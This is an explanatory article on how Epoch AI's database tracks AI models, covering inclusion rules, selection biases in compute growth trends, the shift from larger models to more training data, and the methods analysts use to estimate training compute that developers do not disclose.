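A model can be in a database without having a paper of its own. Epoch AI includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, because other sources confirm that it existed. Epoch AI leaves out a historically important theoretical work on similar machines because it involved no trained model.

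### Notable, frontier and large-scale models

Epoch AI publishes several overlapping subsets of its data on AI models, and authors often quote growth rates for one subset without saying much about the others.

| Subset | Rule | Models in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models | the three conditions for entry | 3,731 |
| Notable | at least one notability criterion | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | over 10^23 FLOP | 521, including uncertain cases |
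| Frontier | top 5 by training compute at release | 138 |

Epoch AI also still defined frontier models as the top 10 at the time of release in July 2026, but had narrowed this to the top 5 by November. The choice has little effect on the growth rate. Under either definition, a model keeps the label after larger ones overtake it, so GPT-3 is still a frontier model even though Grok 4 used over a thousand times as much compute.

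In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues used "large-scale" for models trained with far more compute than the average for their time. The term now covers models above a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so more ordinary models qualify as compute grows. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above the threshold, but only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. A trend fitted to notable models therefore used about a quarter of the large-scale models then on record.

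### Coverage

Of the 3,545 models in the database in June 2026, about half (1,801) were language models from 2018 or later, and 536 were vision models from the same years. Epoch AI considers its coverage of these two groups the most thorough and thinks its coverage of specialized fields such as audio generation is probably less complete. There were 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018, and Epoch AI rates this coverage as fair. The database had only 215 models from the six decades before 2010 across all fields, mostly notable ones from textbooks and reviews.

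Many entries are incomplete. In late November 2026, 64% of all entries had a parameter count, but only 38%, or 1,429 models, had a figure for training compute. Even fewer had the details needed to calculate compute from hardware, with 32% naming the type of chip, 23% the number of chips and 15% the training time. Growth rate calculations have to leave out models without a compute figure, which include some of the largest closed models.

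Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new models every week, and its staff add others by hand. The most prominent releases usually appear in the database within days, and major models should be there within two weeks. Less prominent ones can take months. Each entry gives the date of publication, announcement or release, which can be well after training finished. Models that their developers never reveal are not included.

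### How selection can bias the growth rate

Selection biases, like errors in the compute estimates, change the estimated growth rate only if they affect recent and older models to different degrees.

The cost rule is the most obvious problem, because it selects models by nearly the same quantity that the trend is meant to measure. It counts an expensive model as notable even if nobody cites or uses it. Hardly any model of the early 2010s could have cost a million dollars, since most used eight graphics chips or fewer. The rule therefore adds high-compute models to recent years and almost none to earlier ones, which makes growth look faster.

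Suppose, as a made-up example, that training compute truly grows by a factor of 4 each year, and that the share of models included only because of their cost rises steadily from zero to a fifth over 13 years. If those models use 100 times as much compute as the rest, the average on a logarithmic scale ends up 0.4 powers of ten too high. This would raise the measured growth rate from 4 to about 4.3 times a year. If the same change happened over three years, the measured rate would be about 5.4 times a year. This kind of bias therefore has a fairly small effect on long-run estimates, but it can distort estimates for the last few years much more.

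The wait for citations also makes recent growth look faster than it was. A small model may need years to collect enough citations, while a very large one is notable on the day of its release. The most recent years are therefore short of small models, which raises their average compute. The higher citation threshold lengthens the wait, but it also removes some older, low-compute models that never reached 5,000 citations, which would make long-run growth look slower. The net effect of the higher threshold is therefore hard to guess.

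There is some evidence that these delays are real. In May 2025 the database showed a slight decline since 2021 in the number of notable models with compute estimates. A copy from a year earlier showed the decline starting in an earlier year. A real decline would have kept the same starting year, whereas one caused by missing entries starts later as staff fill them in. Epoch AI thinks that the decline was mostly due to incomplete coverage, though developers had also become more secretive and part of it might have been real. The AI Index's finding that fewer notable models came out in 2025 (95) than in 2024 (98) calls for the same caution, because it uses a snapshot taken only six weeks after the end of 2025.

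Famous models are over-represented throughout, and the direction of this bias is less clear. Sevilla and colleagues expected it to make growth look slower, because the largest and best-known models in their data had a longer doubling time than the others. Their results support this only for the later years. Removing the large-scale models shortens the doubling time by almost a month for 2016 to 2022, but doesn't change it for 2010 to 2022. Over the longer period, adding these models near the end steepens the trend line about as much as their slower growth flattens it.

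The scarcity of old systems in the databases probably makes growth look slower. Obscure recent models are much easier to find than obscure models from the 1970s, so a larger search mostly adds small models to the later years, which lowers that end of the trend line. For this reason, Sevilla and colleagues expected a bigger dataset to lengthen the pre-2010 doubling time slightly. This has little effect on the commonly used growth rates, which start in 2010, although coverage is also thinner for the years up to 2018 than for later years.

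The mix of fields has shifted too. Vision models slightly outnumber language models in the entries for 2010 to 2018, but since then language models have outnumbered vision models by more than three to one. This shift raises the overall growth rate, because by early 2022 the trend line for language models was about 30 times higher than the one for vision models. Much of the shift reflects a real change in what developers were building. Whether it counts as a bias depends on whether the question is about AI as a whole or one kind of model.

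The estimate of long-run growth has barely changed. Sevilla and colleagues' main fit, based on 98 models from 2010 to 2022, gave growth of 4.4 times a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI gave the same rate for notable models since 2010, using far more data and different criteria. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a few choices about which papers to include, although both estimates could share a bias.

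These problems affect frontier models less, because frontier models qualify for inclusion as soon as they are released, their developers usually announce them, and Epoch AI looks for them first. The main source of error in the data on these models is the compute figures.

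## Larger models until 2021, more training data since

By the 6ND rule, a language model's training compute is proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it processes in training. From February 2019 to October 2021, training compute grew almost entirely because models had more parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG had about 350 times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-2 but processed only about 1.3 times as many tokens, so its training took about 450 times as much compute. Over the next 33 months, compute grew because models were trained on more data. Llama 3.1 405B had about a quarter fewer parameters than Megatron-Turing NLG but processed 58 times as many tokens, so its training took 44 times as much compute.

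### Measured growth rates

Parameter counts grew fastest in the years just after 2018. In *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) studied 237 notable systems and found that the number of parameters doubled about every 40 months between 1952 and 2018 (interval 36 to 41 months). Between 2018 and 2022, it doubled every 4.0 months (interval 3.5 to 4.3 months), or about eightfold growth a year.

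That second trend line explains only 31% of the variation, partly because the models had split into two groups. From 2020 on, many models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but very few fell in between. The smaller models doubled in size every eight months. The 27 larger models showed no clear growth, with an interval for the annual change in size that runs from a 60% decrease to a nearly 60% increase. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 opened the gap because it was ten times larger than earlier models. Rivals then had a reason to build the cheapest model that could beat it, which would keep their models close to GPT-3's size.

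Growth looks steadier over a longer period. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) reports that since 2010 the parameter counts of AI models have doubled about every year and their training datasets have doubled every nine to ten months, which is a factor of 2.3 to 2.5 a year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows by a factor of 4.6 to 5.0 a year, a little more than the article's own figure of doubling about every six months, or a factor of 4 a year. An exact match is unlikely because many database entries lack one of the three figures, and the datasets of image models consist of pictures rather than tokens.

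Language datasets have grown faster than datasets in general. Our World in Data estimates that they have tripled in size each year since 2010, while Epoch AI, using models up to August 2025, estimates that they have grown by a factor of 3.7 each year. Neither gives an uncertainty range. Over ten years, the higher rate would make a dataset about eight times as large as the lower rate would.

The size of a dataset can also differ from D in the 6ND rule, because the database counts each data point once, however many times the model goes through it (Our World in Data, 2026). Epoch AI lists GPT-2's dataset at 11 billion data points, but its compute estimate implies that the model processed about 210 billion tokens, or roughly 19 passes through the data. GPT-3's dataset is listed at 370 billion, apparently counted in words. At the usual four tokens to three words, that is about 500 billion tokens,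 but GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion. The units also vary, so Falcon-180B has 2.6 trillion data points in one of Epoch AI's tables, which counts words, and 3.5 trillion in another, which counts tokens.

### From GPT-2 to the open models of 2026

The table below gives tokens processed wherever possible. The figures up to Kimi K2 come mainly from Epoch AI. Those for the two 2026 models come from their Chinese developers, in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*. An asterisk marks a number calculated from the others in its row with the 6ND rule.

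| Model | Date | Parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | 0.21 trillion* | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | all | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 530 billion | all | 0.27 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 |
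| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | all | 0.77 trillion* | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (outside estimates) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 270 billion* | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 670 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
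| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24* |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not on the model card | – |

Google's PaLM was an early example of the shift toward more training data. It was only 2% larger than Megatron-Turing NLG but trained on nearly three times as many tokens and used nearly three times as much compute.

One reason developers changed course is that their models had been too large for their data. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured putting most additional compute into parameters. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers should increase parameters and data together, and it trained its Chinchilla model on 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and took slightly less compute, but performed better. At Chinchilla's ratio, the compute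 that OpenAI spent on GPT-3 would have suited a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The other main reason is the cost of serving users, which *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) links to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so serving takes more compute than training once users have put more than about three times as many tokens through the model as it trained on. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so it can be worth training it on far more data than Chinchilla's ratio would suggest. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, up from 2 trillion for Llama 2 70B, which is the same size.

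Erdil adds that developers improved small models by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering gave developers another reason to limit model size, because users have to wait for the extra tokens.

Among models with published figures, growth in data may now have slowed too. Meta's Llama 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in April 2025, were trained on about 30 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released about a year later, was trained on 33 trillion. If datasets had grown 3.7 times a year, they would have more than tripled in that time. According to Epoch AI, the largest public datasets are about ten times larger than the ones used to train the largest models, so the amount of raw text is not the immediate limit. But the public datasets are unfiltered, and much of their text may be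 of little use. Three developers are too few to establish a trend, especially as the companies with the most compute rarely publish their token counts.

### Total and active parameters

Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 2.8 trillion total parameters, but only 104 billion of them, or 3.7%, are active for a given token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called a router scores 896 experts for each token and sends the token to 16 of them. Two more experts process every token. The model then combines the experts' results and passes them to the next layer.

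The total number of parameters determines how much hardware it takes to run the model, because all the experts have to be in the chips' memory when any of them may be needed for the next token. Only the active parameters count towards training compute, so a developer can add experts, giving the model more room to store what it learns, with little effect on the number of operations per token.

Total parameters can therefore be a very poor guide to training compute. Google's T5-11B, from October 2019, had 11 billion parameters and took 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Its mixture-of-experts model Switch, from January 2021, had about 1.6 trillion parameters, about 145 times as many, but took only 2.5 times as much compute. DeepSeek-V3 has about 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and took about one-eleventh of the compute. Kimi K3 is seven times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but if Moonshot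 AI trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the run took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over half as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

The ratio of training data to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter in language models with downloadable weights has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022, and recent models train at 20 times Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used 400 tokens per active parameter, but only 22 per parameter when all parameters are counted. On that second measure, Kimi K2 used 15.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 21, which are also close to Chinchilla's ratio. Much of the rise in tokens per active parameter therefore comes from the switch to mixture-of-experts designs, which cut the number of active parameters, and not only from larger datasets.

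### Have the largest models stopped growing?

In May 2026 the consultancy Omdia announced that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. The press release, reprinted as BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), does not include a list of models or explain how Omdia treated companies that keep their models' sizes secret.

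For models of known size, the claim is roughly right if it refers to total parameters. The earlier hundredfold growth fits the increase from T5-11B to Switch. According to Our World in Data, the highest parameter count in Epoch AI's database was still 1.6 trillion in January 2025, and that model, QMoE, was a compressed version of Switch. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI calls the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, later exceeded that count. Its weights were released on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai Global. From Switch to Kimi K3, the highest count grew by about 11% a year.

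But the result depends heavily on the starting point, because Switch was exceptionally large for the compute used to train it. From Megatron-Turing NLG, which used ten times as much compute as Switch, to Kimi K3, total parameters grew by about 40% a year, while active parameters fell by four fifths overall.

Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell links the slowdown largely to agents, which get some of their performance from using tools instead of from a larger model. This may partly explain recent years, but the slowdown began before such agents were common. Chinchilla and the cost of serving users explain the earlier years better.

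Nobody outside the companies knows the size of most of the leading models. GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company withheld, according to The Decoder. All the parameter counts in the table are public except GPT-4's. Its 1.8 trillion parameters, 13 trillion tokens and compute figure are outside estimates. Anyone can check the parameter count of an open-weight model by downloading it, but the token count still has to come from the developer.

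Erdil, for example, estimated GPT-4o's size from its speed and price. In late 2024 OpenAI was serving it at 100–150 tokens per second and charging $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Larger models are slower and more expensive to run, so Erdil used a model of serving costs to work out what size would fit both figures. He arrived at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 200 billion parameters, and thought this could easily be off by a factor of two. He guessed 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alan Thompson, who compiles a large table of language models, gives a similar margin of error for his own figures, where a listed size of 2 trillion means roughly 1 to 3 trillion.

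If these guesses are right, the leading models shrank after GPT-4. Erdil did not expect this to last, because the switch to Chinchilla's ratio could happen only once and better chips would make large models cheaper to serve. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

Outside estimates for 2026 suggest that model sizes have risen again. One puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 5.3 trillion. It comes from testing models on factual questions, measuring how scores rise with size among open models, and using that trend to infer each closed model's size from its score. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 51%. But even Kimi K3 has less than a third of the parameters estimated for GPT-5.5, so the estimate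 extends the trend far beyond any model of known size. It could also be too high if closed models learned more facts from better data.

A second estimate is based on the compute available for training and the memory of the chips that serve the models. If one parameter in eight is active, the largest models of 2026 would have about 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active. The two methods give similar totals, but both results are rough estimates.

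Growth from Switch's 1.6 trillion parameters to 10 trillion in 2026 would be about 40% a year, compared with Omdia's 5%. The 2026 model would also have more than twice as many active parameters as PaLM, which had 540 billion. Omdia's figure therefore fits the largest published totals but probably not the largest models in use. For the leading closed models, size may again be contributing to compute growth alongside data.

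## Estimating compute when developers withhold the figures

OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute in 2020, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses almost nothing about how the company made GPT-4. The report describes a Transformer pretrained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It omits the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and the makeup of the dataset, so neither of the usual calculations is possible. Two charts show how performance rose with compute in smaller versions of the model, but they give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. They show that the smaller models used at most a thousandth as much compute as GPT-4, but not how much any of the models used.

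Three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) describes the model as the company's largest yet but gives no figures in its section on data and training.

### How much developers still disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most systematic measure of the decline in disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of which concern compute. On average, companies met 26% of the compute indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney met none. Google, xAI, Amazon and Alibaba each met one, by naming their compute provider.

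Only IBM and Writer, a business software company, disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. Both train models that are cheap by current standards. IBM puts the full cost of its model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Wan and colleagues point out that the models that probably took the most compute come from the companies that disclose the least.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across its 100 indicators rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41. Part of the fall comes from changes to the scoring, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. The companies' behaviour is better evidence of declining transparency. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their practices, but in 2025 only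 30% did. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Meta, which had described the training of Llama 3 in great detail, released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI.

A model's compute can sometimes be estimated even when its score is low. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta don't state their total compute in a form that earns the point, but they publish their models' weights and the size of the training data, which are enough to estimate compute with the 6ND rule. Including IBM and Writer, five of the 13 companies have pretraining compute that is either public or easy to calculate. But even developers of open models sometimes omit a figure needed for the estimate, as Moonshot AI did with the number of training tokens for Kimi K3.

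Developers rarely publish compute figures for their largest models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI compiled a list of 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It describes only one figure, for Inflection-2, as directly reported by the developer. Meta also published a total for Llama 3.1 405B, but Epoch AI's entry estimates compute from the number of parameters and training tokens instead. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and two as speculative. For the other eight models, it gives no figure, only an argument that they were probably above the threshold.

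### Why developers keep quiet

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. It said it would share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, rejected safety as the reason for OpenAI's secrecy. They argued that OpenAI was secretive because competitors could copy what it had built, and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to match GPT-4 soon. The two explanations overlap more than Patel and Wong allow, because if a model is easy to copy, careless developers can copy it too. But the commercial motive alone is enough to explain the secrecy.

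Another reason for secrecy is that copyright holders are suing several developers over training data, which makes it risky to describe a dataset. Outsiders can't use the 6ND rule without knowing the dataset's size. Wan and colleagues think companies may also regard their spending on compute as a competitive advantage, but they stress that companies don't have to be secretive, since IBM earned every point for data and compute. That comparison is a little unfair, because IBM's model has 8 billion parameters and rivals would gain little from knowing how it was trained.

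The companies that declined to take part in the Index gave other reasons. One said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

### From a reported cluster

If the cluster's size and the length of the training run leak, analysts can still use the hardware rule to estimate training compute. The standard estimate for GPT-4 comes from this method.

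Patel and Wong of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, said they had gathered their information on GPT-4 from many sources. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data that the firm analysed suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online copy of the leaked details, gives a utilization of 32–36% and attributes this low figure partly to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

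The only other input is the chip's peak speed. SemiAnalysis gives 6.28 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 20,000 A100s working with 16-bit numbers, which is 3.14 × 10^14 for each chip. Taking the middle of each range, 95 days (8.2 million seconds) and 34%, the calculation is:

25,000 × 3.14 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 8.2 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10^25, and the leak itself includes a total of 2.15 × 10^25.

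The match may not confirm the leaked total, because the leaked utilization may have been calculated from it. Dividing the total by what the cluster could have done at full speed gives a utilization of 32% for 100 days and 35% for 90 days, almost exactly the leaked range. If the utilization was calculated this way, multiplying the figures together again would only reproduce the total. SemiAnalysis has also given the cluster size as about 20,000 chips, with the same total and duration, which would require a utilization of about 42%.

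A more cautious calculation uses only the number of chips and the length of the run, with the 30–50% utilization typical of large runs. The smaller cluster gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days at 30%, and the larger one gives 3.4 × 10^25 over 100 days at 50%. If the leak is roughly accurate, the accepted figure is plausible and probably not wrong by more than a factor of two.

That condition matters because nearly every figure for GPT-4 goes back to the same leak. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still uses the leaked duration of 90 to 100 days to compare new data centers with GPT-4's training run. Estimates for other models depend on GPT-4 too. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25 FLOP, the amount Inflection had reported for Inflection-2,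 because Inflection-2.5 did better on tests than Inflection-2.

Epoch AI used the same approach for xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3, using the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. It estimates 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok-2 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, and rates both estimates as high-precision. xAI shares the lowest overall score in the Transparency Index, so a company can disclose little overall and still reveal enough about its clusters for a decent estimate.

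### From a stated cost

Sometimes the only clue is a price. Dividing the cost of a training run by the price of an hour on one chip gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest is the hardware rule again:

C = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". The table below converts this cost into compute, assuming that Anthropic used Nvidia H100 chips with 16-bit numbers, at a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. The prices cover the range that Epoch AI uses for renting an H100 in 2024.

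| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Price per H100-hour | $3 | $2 | $1.50 |
| H100-hours | 6.7 million | 15 million | 33 million |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Compute (FLOP) | 7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |

The high figure is more than eight times the low one, and the vagueness of "a few" accounts for only a factor of 2.5. If Anthropic used 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, the results could be up to twice as high. What the cost covers is also unclear. A company may or may not include failed attempts and post-training, and it might pay much less than the market price for its chips. Amodei did say that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in the training, which rules out one hidden expense.

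Anthropic said only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and listed 3.4 × 10^25, which is close to the middle on a logarithmic scale. The listed figure looks much more precise than the evidence behind it. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the known training cost and Scaleway's GPU rental prices.

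### From test scores

For many closed models there is no leak and no price, but there are always test scores, because developers want to advertise them. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a score is some evidence of compute. Epoch AI calls its method for using this evidence imputation. It has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks, including models whose training compute is known.
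2. For each benchmark, fit a curve that gives the score as a function of compute, using only the models with known compute.
3. Read each curve backwards. Find the closed model's score on the vertical axis and look up the compute that goes with it.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.

The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that starts flat, climbs and then levels off near the top score. In its simplest form, with x as the logarithm (base 10) of compute, the score is

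s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where m is the point at which models get half the questions right and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives the formula for reading it backwards:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

This method works well in the steep part of the curve and badly near the top. Suppose k is 2 and m is 24. A model that scores 80% then gets an estimate of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and one that scores 82% gets 5.7 × 10^24, or 16% more. But going from 95% to 97%, a difference that a few badly worded questions could cause, nearly doubles the estimate, from 3.0 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25. Taking the median estimate across benchmarks helps, as long as the model's scores on most of them aren't close to the ceiling.

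The choice of reference models matters just as much, because developers learn to get better scores from the same compute. A curve fitted to old models would therefore overestimate the compute used to train new ones. To avoid this, Epoch AI used only models that scored at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute. It removed a model from the data, refitted the curves and estimated the model's compute from its scores. In one set of tests, it removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

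| Model | Removed from the data | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | alone | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen2 | alone | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | alone | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 8B | with its family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1x too low |
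| Llama 3 70B | with its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2x too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | with its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2x too high |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. DeepSeek-V2 was the worst case because it scored as well as a typical model with 4.6 times as much compute, and the method cannot distinguish an efficient model from a large one.

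An average error of 2.2 is good for a method that needs no information from the developer. But the results cover only six models, all with published details, and the largest took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. People need the method for closed models, which are often newer and may be larger than any reference model. Epoch AI declined to give a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because it was newer than the other models and its scores would probably have led to an overestimate.

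Even this method doesn't work for video generators, because they have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI instead compared OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Users preferred the output of Sora and Veo 2, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI concluded that the two models had probably taken more than 10^25 FLOP. That is a reasonable guess, but it gives a likely minimum rather than a specific figure.

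### Reasoning models and circular arguments

Imputation does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Their scores come partly from the extra computing they do while answering, and partly from a kind of post-training that raises scores with far less compute than additional pretraining would need. The curves come from models without either advantage, so applying them to a reasoning model would attribute the whole improvement to training compute.

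Estimating a reasoning model's training compute from its benchmark scores could produce a large error. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the factor depends on the benchmark. A reasoning model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore score like an ordinary model trained with 3 × 10^26. For this reason, Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has no compute figures for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI infers only that each builds on a model at least as good as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and so probably took over 10^25 FLOP.

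Compute figures imputed from benchmark scores are also unsuitable for studying how steeply scores rise with compute. If a researcher adds ten closed models with imputed compute to the data, their points will lie close to the old curve because their compute was estimated from it. The fit will look tighter, although the ten models have added no information. Studies of efficiency have the same problem, since a closed model that reached its score with very little compute would look no more efficient than the others. Epoch AI therefore advises leaving these figures out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that users can filter them.

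### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives entries in its database one of three confidence grades. Each grade stands for a 90% interval around the recorded value. The table shows a typical case for each grade and the interval that grade would give if applied to GPT-4's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical case | The same interval around GPT-4's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x | Llama 3.1 405B, with published parameters, tokens and hardware | 7 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 |
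| Likely | within 10x | MedBERT, with known chip and training time but unknown number format | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | within 31x | GPT-4, with hardware and duration from second-hand reports | 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 |

A speculative estimate can be off by a factor of 31, or one and a half orders of magnitude, in either direction. This range seems far too wide for GPT-4, since the bottom is only about twice GPT-3's compute and the top is above Grok 4's. The factor of 3 for "confident" estimates is much too wide for Llama 3.1 405B, where the developer's total and the 6ND rule agree to within 1%. The "confident" label covers everything from a published total to a calculation in which Epoch AI had to guess the utilization.

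Epoch AI gives each entry a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain, so a model with well-known compute can have a poor grade because its parameter count is a guess. Epoch AI's labels also vary. In its documentation, GPT-4 is the standard example of a speculative estimate, while the mid-2025 list, which uses a different scale, labels the same figure "low-precision". Its charts mark speculative values with a small question mark, which is easy to lose when someone copies the chart or quotes only the growth rate.

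### Two answers for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI used the model's benchmark scores to estimate that its training took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's compute. Evidence about hardware and cost suggests that the figure was considerably higher.

To work out what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. These ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the true values could fall outside them. The evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI calculated the cost from the cluster's size, the training time and the rental price because it considered this evidence better than what it had on the number of operations.

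The cost figures for GPT-4.5 vary. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less, but also uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining in a worked illustration. All of these can be turned into compute by assuming 16-bit numbers, a utilization of 40% and, for the costs, $2 per H100-hour:

| Evidence | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
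|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3x |
| Cost of $200 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7x |
| Cluster and duration (63,000 H100s for 122 days, the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale) | 2.6 × 10^26 | 13x |
| Cost of $500 million, as an upper value | 3.6 × 10^26 | 17x |

The hardware and cost rows probably share some of the same evidence, so they can't be used to confirm one another. But all of them are hard to reconcile with the benchmark figure. Even 40,000 chips running for 90 days at 30% utilization would have done 9.2 × 10^25 operations. The middle case would come out at 6.4 × 10^25 only if the chips ran at less than 10% of their peak speed.

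In its note on Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI treats GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 as similar in scale, yet the training compute figure it lists for Grok-3 is seven times higher than the one for GPT-4.5.

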